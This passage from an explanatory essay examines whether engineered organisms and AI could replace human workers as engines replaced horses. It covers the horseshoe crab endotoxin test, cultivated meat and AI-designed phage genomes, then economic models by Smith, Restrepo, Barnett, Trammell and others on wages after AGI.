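These changes had little effect on the number of cattle and pigs, because farmers raised them for meat and milk, and the pancreases and stomachs were by-products. The number of horses had also held up as long as machines did only some of their work.

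### The horseshoe crab test

Drug makers must test injectable drugs for endotoxins, fragments of bacteria that can cause fever or fatal shock. From the 1940s to the 1970s, they injected samples into rabbits and watched for fever, killing hundreds of thousands of rabbits a year, according to *Saving the horseshoe crab* (Maloney, Phelan and Simmons, 2018). Horseshoe crab blood made a better test possible because it clots on contact with endotoxin.

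Workers catch horseshoe crabs, drain up to a third of their blood and return most of them to the sea. They separate out the blood cells and burst them in distilled water, which releases the clotting enzymes. A technician mixes this extract with a sample of the drug. Any endotoxin in the sample activates an enzyme called factor C, which starts a chain of reactions that forms a gel. The Scientist's *From LAL to Recombinant Cascade Reagents*, an article co-written by a company that sells these tests, dates the FDA's recognition of the method to 1977.

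Scientists in Singapore cloned the gene for factor C in 1997. *A Study on the Application of Recombinant Factor C (rFC) Assay* reports that they made the enzyme in several kinds of host cell, so the test no longer needed crabs. In the recombinant test, endotoxin activates factor C, which cuts another molecule and makes it fluoresce, and the brightness shows how much endotoxin is present. This test went on sale in 2003. Maloney and colleagues, two of whom work for a conservation group that campaigns for the switch, reviewed ten studies and concluded that it works at least as well as the crab extract.

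The use of horseshoe crabs has nevertheless risen. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Review of the Interstate Fishery Management Plan* (2025) reports that 480,914 crabs were collected for medical use on the US Atlantic coast in 2010 and 1,073,329 in 2024. It estimates that 184,693 died in 2024, assuming that 15% of bled crabs die after release. *Atlantic Horseshoe Crabs and Endotoxin Testing* (Gorman, 2020) cites experiments with death rates from 8.3% to 29.8%.

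Maloney and colleagues blame the slow change mainly on regulation and patents. Companies that wanted to use the new test had to do extra work to validate it, and until 2018 a patent limited them to a single supplier for an essential safety check. Maloney and colleagues describe the test's price as competitive, but *The yield of Limulus amoebocyte lysate*, a 2025 paper on getting more extract from crab blood, reports that the recombinant test is more expensive and that some laboratories would need new instruments. The expected savings were small compared with the cost of a delayed drug.

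Regulators have removed some of these obstacles. Europe's official drug standards included the recombinant test in 2020, as *Outstanding Contributions of LAL Technology to Pharmaceutical and Medical Science* notes, and the US standards body followed in 2025. In September 2026 the FDA announced that, after a joint review with five other regulators, it had approved a protocol that lets a manufacturer switch several products to a recombinant test.

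| Product | First made in engineered cells | On the market | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1978 | 1982 | 80% of patients in England switched by 1989 |
| Rennet | Early 1980s | 1990 | 80% to 90% of US and British cheese by about 2008 |
| Endotoxin test | 1997 | 2003 | Medical use of crabs more than doubled from 2010 to 2024 |

The speed of replacement seems to have depended on how many companies had to act. A few manufacturers could switch the insulin supply, but every drug company had to change its own safety procedures to replace horseshoe crab blood.

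### Products from human bodies

Engineered cells have also replaced products of the human body. Doctors used to treat children who lacked growth hormone with hormone from the glands of corpses. In 1985 the United States stopped this because some patients had developed a fatal brain disease, and hormone made by bacteria took its place. In 1992, hamster cells with a human gene began to supply a clotting factor for hemophilia that had previously come from donated blood.

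Companies still pay Americans for blood plasma, though, and US donors supply most of the plasma for the world's medicines. Immunoglobulin, one of the main products made from plasma, is a mixture of antibodies from thousands of donors who have fought off different infections. An engineered cell can easily make one kind of molecule, but copying a mixture built up by thousands of immune systems is much harder. Selling plasma rarely brings in enough to live on.

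### Why milk and meat are harder to replace

Insulin and chymosin are valuable in tiny amounts. A gram of pure chymosin can curdle more than a tonne of milk. A diabetic uses half a gram of insulin a year, while an average American eats roughly 100 kilograms of meat, about 200,000 times as much. If growing and purifying a product in sterile tanks cost $50 a kilogram, it would add 2.5 cents to the cost of a year's insulin and $5,000 to the cost of a year's meat.

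The California company Perfect Day put a cow's gene for a whey protein into a fungus, which releases the protein as it feeds on sugar in a tank. The FDA raised no objection to its use in food in 2020, and ice cream made with the protein went on sale, but cows still supply nearly all the world's milk protein.

Cows supply protein cheaply. Skim milk powder is about one-third protein, so at $3 a kilogram it provides protein for about $9 a kilogram. If a microbe needed eight kilograms of sugar at 50 cents each to make a kilogram of protein, the sugar alone would cost $4. To match milk powder's price, the producer would have to cover tanks, power, staff and purification with the remaining $5. A producer can more easily cover its costs by selling a particular protein for its special properties than by competing with milk powder.

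Producers of cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, face a harder version of the same problem. They take cells from an animal, grow them in a tank of warm liquid with sugar, amino acids and growth signals, then harvest them and shape them into food. Animal cells typically double about once a day, while some bacteria can double every half hour, so a single bacterium in the tank could have trillions of descendants within a day, enough to ruin the batch. A cow has an immune system to fight bacteria, keeps itself warm and delivers food to its own cells, while a factory has to pay for each of these separately.

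The first cultivated burger cost €250,000 in 2013. In 2021 the company later called Believer Meats said it could make chicken breast for $7.70 a pound. It raised about $387 million and built a factory in North Carolina with a planned capacity of 12,000 tonnes a year, roughly a thousand times the entire US industry's output in 2023. According to Il Fatto Alimentare's *Carne coltivata*, the company closed in late 2025 without selling any meat.

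The Dutch company Meatable closed around the same time. Its former chief executive, Jeff Tripician, said that even at large scale the price would be ten times that of conventional protein, according to EFA News' *Carne coltivata*. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* reports that cultivated meat and seafood companies attracted just $74 million in investment in 2025.

Supporters put more of the blame on governments. Italy, Hungary and seven US states have banned the sale of cultivated meat, and Wilkins, in *Lab Grown Meat Is Failing For One Key Reason, Analyst Claims*, describes companies that need approval in order to grow but cannot afford the long approval process until they have grown. Singapore approved sales in 2020, but at least three companies have since struggled there, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore lab-grown seafood firm Avant Proteins winding up*. This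 suggests that approval is not enough, although Singapore is a small market.

The companies doing better mostly avoid competing with ordinary chicken or beef. The Australian company Vow sells unusual meats to restaurants and reports that its sales have grown 30-fold. Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026) describes British pet food containing cultivated chicken, and a French company, Parima, that is seeking EU approval to use duck cells in products like foie gras. Parima won approval in Singapore in April 2026, and its chief executive says it can now produce tons at a reasonable price. Europe's food safety authority may give its first scientific opinion on cultivated meat in early 2027.

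AI and robots could make cultivated meat much cheaper, but they could also cut the cost of raising animals. Cultivated meat could save the most by replacing beef, because cattle use most of their feed to maintain their bodies. Chickens turn feed into meat far more efficiently, so replacing them would save less.

### New uses for animals

The crab test is also an example of new technology creating work for an animal. In 1880 people took over 4 million horseshoe crabs from Delaware Bay alone for fertilizer, according to Gorman. A century later the blood test gave the crabs a much more valuable use, and most now return to the sea alive. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's models show that the number of mature females in the Delaware Bay region has risen steadily since 2012. Regulators also limited the catch for bait during that period.

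Genetic engineering has also created new uses for farm animals. In 2009 the FDA approved an anti-clotting drug extracted from the milk of goats that carry a human gene. Since 2024, surgeons have transplanted kidneys from gene-edited pigs into living patients. In these cases engineering complements the animal, because it makes the animal's body more valuable.

People might benefit in a similar way. If AI designs many more drugs, for example, companies will need more paid volunteers to test them, at least until regulators accept other evidence. But new uses tend to need few animals. A herd of goats can supply a drug to a whole country, while the horse population depended on work on millions of farms.

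### Genomes written by AI

To design a whole organism, engineers would have to write its genome, which is all of its DNA. AI can now write genomes for some of the simplest viruses. A team led by Brian Hie at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome language models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. These models predict DNA letters much as chatbots predict words. The team published the results in *Science* in August 2026.

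According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, the researchers first trained the models on DNA from millions of organisms, leaving out viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and then on about 14,000 genomes related to a well-studied phage called ΦX174. The models generated thousands of candidates, and the team built 285 of them and put them into *E. coli*. Sixteen of these, or about 6%, produced working viruses. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), some killed bacteria better than the natural phage, and a mixture of the new phages worked against bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

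The designs stayed fairly close to nature. Financial Express reports 67 to 392 mutations relative to the closest natural strain, or at most about 7% of the phage's roughly 5,400 DNA letters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise notes that the working genomes fell within a narrow range around known sequences.

A phage is also much simpler than a cell, because it borrows the machinery of the bacterium it infects. According to Qazinform's *AI takes a step toward designing synthetic life*, Evo 2 has generated a genome inspired by *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 580,000 letters of DNA, but the generated genome exists only on a computer. Researchers would still have to build it and test it in a cell. Small errors matter because, as the synthetic biologist Nico Claassens says in the article, "You cannot design life 70%."

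That genome is about 100 times as long as the phage's. If it consisted of 100 phage-length pieces that all had to work, each would need about a 97% chance of working for the whole genome to match the phages' 6% success rate (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Engineers can make the task easier by testing and repairing pieces separately, but designing whole cells in one attempt will require far more accurate models.

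An organism that did general work would be much harder still. Its DNA would have to direct the growth of muscles, nerves and a brain from a single cell, and no one knows how to write such instructions from scratch. The organism would then need to learn its job. Engineers are more likely to start with an existing animal and change a few traits, as breeders do. Safety rules would slow engineers down too. In a commentary published with the phage study, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University called for a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

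### Could someone design a better body?

The long-run argument against the human body is that evolution did not optimize it for any economic task. Natural selection favored ancestors who survived and had children, whether or not they would have been good at picking strawberries for ten hours a day. People sleep for about a third of their lives, take roughly 18 years to grow up, and maintain organs that no employer needs. Evolution also had to work by small changes to existing animals, and each change had to produce an animal that could survive. A designer could start again, so there should be a better design for any given task.

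There is good evidence that engineered organisms can replace living bodies at narrow tasks. A pancreas makes insulin for one animal, and extraction yielded only one part in 8,000 of the organ's weight, whereas engineered bacteria can produce the hormone in bulk. Breeders have also greatly changed the animals that evolution produced. In a University of Alberta experiment, chickens of a 2005 strain weighed about 4.2 kilograms at eight weeks, compared with about 0.9 kilograms for a 1957 strain on the same feed.

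Specialization also has drawbacks for these birds, since fast-growing chickens often suffer from leg and heart problems. A design that is better at one task may be worse at others, so even if a better body could be built for each task, one body might not be better at all of them. An employer could use many specialized organisms instead, but someone would have to develop, feed and house each kind, whereas people can change jobs after a few weeks of training.

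Physical limits also constrain engineered organisms. Some enzymes already work almost as fast as the molecules they act on can reach them, so redesigning them would barely speed them up. An engineered animal would still have to eat, so it would be at the same disadvantage as people when crops compete with solar panels for land.

Organs that look useless to an employer may be doing necessary work. Cultivated meat is grown without the rest of the cow, and so far it has cost more than raising the whole animal, because the factory has to replace the immune system, blood supply and skin. A human body without its seemingly useless organs might have the same problem. A worker that could heal itself and survive outside a sterile room would need much of what had been removed.

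Development cost determines which organisms anyone would try to develop. Suppose a new organism costs $10 billion to develop and saves employers $2,000 a year on each job it takes over. It would pay for itself in five years if it replaced a million workers, but would take 500 years if it replaced only 10,000. Better AI could cut the development cost and make smaller markets worthwhile, but the organism would also have to be cheaper than a robot, which may be easier to design and does not need food when idle.

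Some customers will also want a human to do the work, however well another organism could do it. The more closely a designed organism matched a person's abilities, the more likely it would be to have interests like a person's. An organism that could learn any job might also be able to suffer or refuse to work, and a legislature might give it a right to rest or to be paid. That would remove much of the reason for making it.

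## If machines can do everything, does comparative advantage still guarantee a living?

If robots, software and engineered organisms eventually did every job better than people, people would still have a comparative advantage in something, like the person in the earlier example who cooks five meals an hour. But the machine cooks five meals in three minutes, so the person can earn at most $5 an hour if the machine rents for $100 an hour, and 50 cents an hour if it rents for $10.

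Even if machines do everything better, leaving people idle would waste their labor, so there is still a reason to give them some tasks. But Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, considers the pay for those tasks highly uncertain. The cook's pay would depend first on the cost of machine time.

### Could scarce compute keep wages high?

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that even if AI one day becomes better than people at every task, machine time could stay so valuable that most people would still have well-paid jobs. This optimistic argument drew a great deal of criticism. In one of his examples, a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. The same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it for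 the appointment would waste $1,000. The AI should therefore do the engineering and the human doctor should see the patient.

This works only if something limits the supply of AI without limiting the supply of people, as the hours in the day limited the master weaver in Lancashire. Smith thinks compute could be such a limit, since human brains and muscles don't use any. Energy could not, because people and machines both need it.

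AI could also make customers much richer. Smith suggests that if average income reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. The reply to critics who expect compute to become almost free is that a richer society would find more uses for it, so buyers with the best uses would always outbid those with the worst. In the cook example, growing wealth would raise the machine's rent, making three minutes of its time worth more.

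The argument therefore depends on the rent staying high as the number of machines grows. A fixed stock of chips would not ensure this. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation and scarcity, finds that compute earns a lasting rent only while its users keep reaching the limit of how much work it can do.

### What does it cost to copy a worker?

Nobody could make a second master weaver for the Lancashire workshop, but factories can make more machines. Suppose the cooking machine costs $200,000 to build, lasts 50,000 hours and needs $1 an hour for power and repairs. It then costs $5 an hour before interest. At a rent of $100 an hour, a new machine would pay for itself in about 12 weeks of continuous work, so investors would keep building them until the rent fell toward $5. The cook could then earn at most 25 cents an hour. In the long run, the ceiling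 on pay depends on the cost of building and running a machine that does the same work, including the energy and land it uses.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show that rising wages can eventually make even expensive robots profitable. If a robot that does one person's work costs $300,000 a year, nobody will buy it to replace a worker who earns $60,000. But if growth keeps lifting pay, the worker's wage will stop rising at $300,000, because above that employers would buy the robot instead.

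*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* points to a conflict between two principles with plenty of historical support. When a population grows, people find new productive things to do, and wages hold up in the long run. When demand for a manufactured product grows, producers learn to make it more cheaply, and its price falls. The principles conflict because AI workers would be both a growing population and a manufactured product.

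The blogger Steve Newman raised this objection in a March 2024 email exchange, *Conversation with Noah Smith*. He asked why an owner interested only in wealth would keep people fed and housed when the same resources could go into more chip factories, solar panels and mining robots. At any given moment the owner might gain something by employing people, but could gain more by turning the farmland that fed them into a solar farm.

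Smith replied that comparative advantage needs some limit on how much compute the owner can build, and that whether such a limit exists depends on technology. One sign of a limit is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much, so something specific to chips must be making the factories more expensive. Newman answered that companies could keep building factories anyway, and Smith agreed.

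The two also agreed that if technology set no limit, governments could set one by capping the electricity that data centers use, or share out the income from natural resources. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, a new introduction presented it as a case for laws that stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy people need. Newman had already observed, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, that this defense relies on politics instead of economics.

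AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food. Smith gives a precedent from India in the late 1800s, where growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

Newman also argues that people's work may be worse as well as slower. Suppose an AI doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 to a patient, and more chips bring its price down to $500. The patient who chooses it comes out $500 ahead. The human doctor's appointment is worth only $200, so the patient would prefer the AI even if the human worked for free. Customers can still eat a slow cook's meals, but five poor operations cannot replace one good one. Explaining a job to a person may also take longer than having the AI do it.

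### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, offers a more general account of how pay depends on machine time. People, compute or both can do each kind of work:

work done = hours of human labor + compute used ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that matches an hour of a person's work. For the cook, α is three minutes of machine time. For work that nobody yet knows how to automate, α is infinite.

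Restrepo defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of valuable work, so that enough compute could do any job. Some jobs might still take so much compute that people would do them more cheaply. The model covers physical work by counting energy and machinery as part of compute. It treats the human touch, such as a therapist's, as something that would take a great deal of compute to match. The other main assumption is that compute keeps growing without limit.

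The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and it becomes ever more expensive if it doesn't. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming enormously expensive. Restrepo suggests that examples might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

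In the long run, compute does all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. This seems to contradict Ricardo. If people have a comparative advantage in building houses and AI has one in designing them, it would seem best for each to specialize.

However, compute grows while the number of people doesn't. After a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the AI could produce 1,000 times as many designs, but the same builders could put up only as many houses as before. Another house would then be worth far more than another design, so some of the compute would be better used for building. The same happens with any bottleneck work that people try to keep for themselves.

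Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialize completely. When one country is much larger, it may make both goods, and its own opportunity costs then set the price at which they trade. In the example of reports and meals, the price could be anywhere between 0.2 and 1 report per meal. If there are so many machines that some of them cook, the price settles at 1 report per meal, because a machine gives up one report for each meal it cooks. This is the best possible price for the person, who can buy five reports with an hour of cooking. But a machine writes five reports in three minutes, so the person's hour buys only three minutes of machine time.

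People in Restrepo's model therefore earn the value of the compute they save by doing the most compute-intensive work they can. Those who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than that, because if they earned more, it would be worth automating their jobs.

How better software affects the cook's maximum pay depends on which tasks it speeds up. If the machine becomes twice as fast at cooking only, it makes five meals in 90 seconds and the cook's maximum pay halves. If it becomes twice as fast at everything, the cook's maximum pay buys as many goods as before, because the machine now produces as much in 90 seconds as it used to in three minutes.

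Total output grows with compute while the total value of human work does not, so labor's share of output tends to zero. Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain may perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, all the world's computers together about 10²¹, and the computers of the distant future perhaps 10⁵⁴.

By those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If compute doubled every year, computers would match brains in 16 to 23 years, and people would then supply half of the total. With compute at 10⁵⁴, people's share would be almost nothing. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the compute in a brain may be a poor guide to the compute needed to do a person's job. For example, a computer can do a simple sum in one operation, but a brain may need the equivalent of billions.

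### Would wages fall below their level before AGI?

Workers can be paid well even when labor's share of income is close to zero, if output is large enough. Restrepo proves that, in the model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before any work was automated, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to.

Suppose average pay was $60,000 a year before AGI and has since fallen to $50,000. If 1,000 workers with a typical mix of skills move into the zone, the rest of the economy loses the $50 million they were adding, and they produce $60 million inside the zone, as they would have before AGI. Total output rises by $10 million. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so average pay could not have fallen to $50,000. Any employer could have made money by running such a zone, and competition for workers would have raised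 average pay to at least $60,000.

The proof concerns the total, so it doesn't protect everyone. A translator could lose most of their income while a plumber gains. The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources, so the zone needs nothing that AI companies want.

This assumption fails if AI companies can bid for the land. Suppose each worker in the zone produces $60,000 a year on land that rents for $5,000, and so keeps $55,000. If AI companies then offer $45,000 for the same land, a worker who matches the offer keeps $15,000. Pay outside the zone can therefore fall to $15,000 before anyone has a reason to move in.

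Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails when other resources are scarce, and gives a weaker result in a footnote: combined wages and land rents would still rise, and people own the land. This helps landowners, but people with only their labor to sell may not earn a living. Restrepo also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm.

In *Discussion*, a response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain even without the problem of land. Today's economy is already partly automated, so the wages of an economy with no automation are a poor guide to what workers stand to lose. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep workers from being paid the value of their work, and that scarce materials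 such as rare earths could limit growth.

Thompson and colleagues also question how quickly the economy would reach this state. Annual gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% between 1994 and 2003 to 4% between 2015 and 2018. Some automation may stay expensive. They cite an estimate that employing people for visual tasks computers can already do could remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

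Their evidence that some abilities need huge amounts of compute is out of date. They pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out and applying unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI had scored 16% and people averaged 62%. Leading AI systems have since passed that human average. The cost of automating work may still matter, but this test is no longer evidence that AI would take very long to match people.

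### Barnett's argument about land

Matthew Barnett's argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* centers on land. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. It would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers. If AI workers multiplied faster than factories, roads and equipment, each extra worker would add less output, and wages would fall. That shortage might be temporary, because AI workers could build more of these things.

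They could not build much more land. Barnett uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Nᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor (human and artificial), K is capital and N is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to its input. The wage is the marginal product of labor, or a × Y ÷ L.

Suppose labor and capital both grow by a factor of m while land and technology stay the same. Output then grows by a factor of m¹⁻ᶜ, where c is land's exponent. There are m times as many workers, so the wage is multiplied by m¹⁻ᶜ ÷ m, or m⁻ᶜ. Landowners receive the fraction c of output from the same amount of land, so rent grows as fast as output. If labor and capital grow 1,000-fold and c is 0.1, wages fall by about half (1,000⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.5) and land rent rises about 500-fold.

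| Land's exponent | Wage after 1,000-fold growth in labor and capital | Land rent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% of its old level | About 710 times its old level |
| 0.1 | 50% | About 500 times |
| 0.3 | 13% | About 125 times |

Better technology can undo the fall in wages. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling A would return wages to their old level. But it would also double the rent, so an hour's pay would still rent only a thousandth as much land as before. This matters most for food and housing, which take a lot of land, unless technology also reduces the land needed to feed and house a person.

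Barnett expects technology to keep pace with the growing number of AI workers for some time, and thinks wages could stay stable or even rise for many years after AGI. But progress must eventually slow. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI workers would keep pushing wages down.

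Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor. If pay dropped below subsistence, people died, workers became scarcer and pay recovered. With AGI, the floor would be the upkeep cost of an AI worker. By the earlier estimate, the land that feeds one person, who runs on about 100 watts, could supply machines with more than 1,000 watts, enough for two humanoid robots drawing 400 watts each. To win a bid for that land, a person would have to produce more than the two robots could, after subtracting the cost of the robots and solar panels.

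Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses, not results from the formula, and they allow for customers who prefer human workers and laws that protect workers. Barnett is still broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity.

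### Why wages might rise instead

In February 2025 the economist Trammell argued in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that theory alone cannot settle whether wages would rise or fall. Full automation would greatly increase output but reduce labor's share of it, and a worker's pay depends on both.

If a robot could do a day's valuable work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, power companies could charge a lot for that kilowatt-hour. Trammell makes this point in response to the common intuition that nobody would pay a person well for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour. That intuition assumes the price of electricity would stay the same. The earlier example, in which the rent of a cooking machine fell from $100 to $5, considered only one machine, so it similarly left out changes in other prices. If machines made everything, other goods would get cheaper too.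 If all their prices fell 20-fold, the cook's 25 cents would buy what $5 had bought before.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigration doubled the population and the number of tools and buildings also doubled, each worker would produce as much as before and wages would not change. Immigrants with different skills would raise the total pay of existing workers, although workers with the same skills as the immigrants might earn less. Robots that are close but imperfect substitutes for people would have the same effect.

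Trammell illustrates this with the formula Y = (√(AK) + √(BL))², where AK measures the work capital can do and BL measures the work people can do. With BL fixed at 1 and one worker, it gives these results:

| Work capital can do (AK) | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

The labor share almost disappears while the wage rises 50-fold. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why a falling labor share does not by itself mean falling pay. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, find a milder version of this in the past. They estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth from 1954 to 2019, but find that the effect reverses once the labor share drops below a certain level.

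Whether wages rise depends partly on what happens to output when labor and capital both double. Trammell summarizes the possibilities as follows:

| When labor and capital double, output | If robots are close but imperfect substitutes | If robots are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

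In Barnett's case, output less than doubles and robots are perfect substitutes for human workers. Barnett commented under the post that he and its author had found almost the same conditions for falling wages, but he considered those conditions fairly plausible.

They differ mainly in how much they think scarce land and materials would matter. Trammell thinks the effect is weak near current conditions, because little of today's output pays for natural resources. Trammell and Korinek put the share below 5% and not rising appreciably, and note that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If land's exponent in the production function is 0.05, labor and capital would have to grow by a factor of 10²⁰ to cut wages by 90%.

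The share could rise, though. Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines can't make up for a shortage of land, landowners eventually receive almost all income. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* adds that scarcity rents rise when automated goods become so cheap that people spend less on them in total, which leaves them more to bid for land.

Trammell also describes a way wages could fall without a shortage of land, one that economists tend to overlook. People need equipment to be productive, and its owners may prefer to invest in robots. Suppose equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people. If the return on robots quadruples, investors cut the equipment available to workers to an eighth of its previous level, and wages halve. To prevent this, the technology that helps human workers would have to improve at least half as fast as the robots do.

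A reader commenting on *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* points out that workers in this case would be far better off if they walled themselves off. This would again create a zone without AGI, but the zone would have to stop its equipment from leaving. The owners would have a strong reason to move the equipment, because it would earn more elsewhere.

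### How many tasks do people need to keep?

In the emails with Newman, Smith added that people would stay valuable even without any limit on AI if there were things only they could do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that a few such tasks are not enough. In its model, production requires many complementary tasks. Machines can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. AGI is the point at which machines can do them all.

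Suppose an economy's machines can do ten times as much work as its people. When half the tasks are automated, machines do that half and people do the other, so each automated task gets ten times as much work as each human task. Human labor is therefore scarce and well paid. As automation continues, people crowd into fewer tasks while the machines spread out over more. When 10/11 of tasks (about 91%) are automated, every task gets the same amount of work. Beyond that, there are more people than the remaining human tasks need, so some people have to do automated tasks and earn what a machine would earn for the same work.

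The general threshold is K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of work machines can do and L is the amount people can do. More machines raise the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment stays ahead of automation. In an example with these quantities and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise until about 83% of tasks are automated and then drop by about 85%.

Korinek and Suh simulated several paths for automation. If machines become able to do every task over 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation cuts wages but leaves many difficult tasks to people, and wages start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up. Slowing automation can raise wages considerably, but it means giving up a growing share of output.

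A fixed resource such as land or minerals makes the outlook worse. When 10% of income goes to its owners, wages peak after about 10 years and human labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do. The limited supply of the resource holds back investment, so the number of machines can't grow fast enough to keep human labor scarce.

In this model, without a fixed resource, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation. So Restrepo's wage floor and Korinek and Suh's wage collapse can both be right. Wages can lose all their gains from partial automation without falling below where they started, which supports Thompson and colleagues' objection that the starting point is the wrong comparison.

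Trammell disputes the level at which wages would settle after the collapse. That level depends on which features of today's economy the model holds constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and other choices that fit today's economy equally well could give a very different wage. Trammell says Korinek agreed that nothing in particular justified the choice. Smith reads the model as showing wages falling sharply and suddenly, but not to zero. An 85% fall would turn a wage of $30 an hour into $4.50. Whether anyone could live on that would depend on how cheaply machines could produce food and housing, and on how much the machines' owners would pay for the land needed for both.

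## How do people differ from horses?

A horse that earned less than the cost of its feed had nothing else to live on. A person whose pay fell to $4.50 an hour might still own shares, draw a pension, or vote for a government that promised them a pension. Critics of the horse analogy rely heavily on these differences. Some also doubt that pay would fall so far, because they think AI is a much worse substitute for a person than an engine was for a horse.

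### Are people harder to replace?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, developed this objection after readers of an earlier essay asked why AI could not replace people as engines replaced horses. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI that did the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were roughly 100 times better at everything, whereas an AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists.

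When the rates differ, people and machines can specialize, so adding AI raises how much a person can produce. Tabarrok accepts that this doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises.

Engines' advantage over horses varied more by task than Tabarrok suggests. In the earlier plowing example, a tractor equals five horses at plowing and ten at hauling. Horses therefore had a comparative advantage in plowing, the sort of niche that Tabarrok expects people to keep, but most of them still lost their work.

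AI's uneven abilities affect how much people can earn in different jobs. If an AI that costs $10 an hour to run does the work of 1,000 programmers, nobody will pay a programmer more than a cent an hour. If it does the work of only two economists, an economist can earn up to $5 an hour. AGI would by definition set such a limit for every occupation, and the limits would fall as it got cheaper to run.

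Tabarrok also argues that people can use new technology such as tractors, which horses can't drive. Farmers still earn a living although food prices have fallen sharply, because each farmer produces much more. But horses also benefited from new tools, until those tools could work without horses pulling them.

Suppose a tractor and its driver together earn $80 an hour, and the tractor costs $30 an hour to run. The farm can pay the driver up to $50 an hour. If a computer costing $3 an hour can steer just as well, the farm won't pay the driver more than $3, even though the driver is as skilled and the tractor plows as much as before.

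People might then move up to supervising the machines. Tabarrok imagines everyone running a research lab or a company staffed by AI. A theoretical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) offers some support, because a person good at coordination can raise the output of a whole team of machines. Firms in the model pay some people more than the rent of a machine that far exceeds humans in every domain. However, in one scenario where machines steadily improve, pay falls for both coordinators and other productive workers, and the latter eventually leave employment.

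It may also become hard to fit people into work that machines have organized. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in a June 2026 interview with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI. Some products fail if any one step fails, so companies won't trust an unreliable AI with a crucial step, which protects many jobs today. Patel suggested, and Trammell agreed, that people could later be excluded for the same reason, once AIs work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow.

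Suppose a product takes ten steps and machines do each one correctly 99.9% of the time. About 99% of the products will work (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). If a person who is right 95% of the time takes over one step, only about 94% will work. If each product is worth $10,000, the person's mistakes cost nearly $500 per product, so the company would lose money by using the person even if they worked for free.

### Will customers pay more for human work?

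Unlike horses, people are customers as well as workers. When tractors made food cheaper, people could spend their savings on cars or clothes, and little of that money created work for horses. If automation makes people richer, they can spend the extra money on work done by other people. Tabarrok notes that Google made research far cheaper, but that people spend little of that gain on Google itself and a lot of it on health care and restaurant service.

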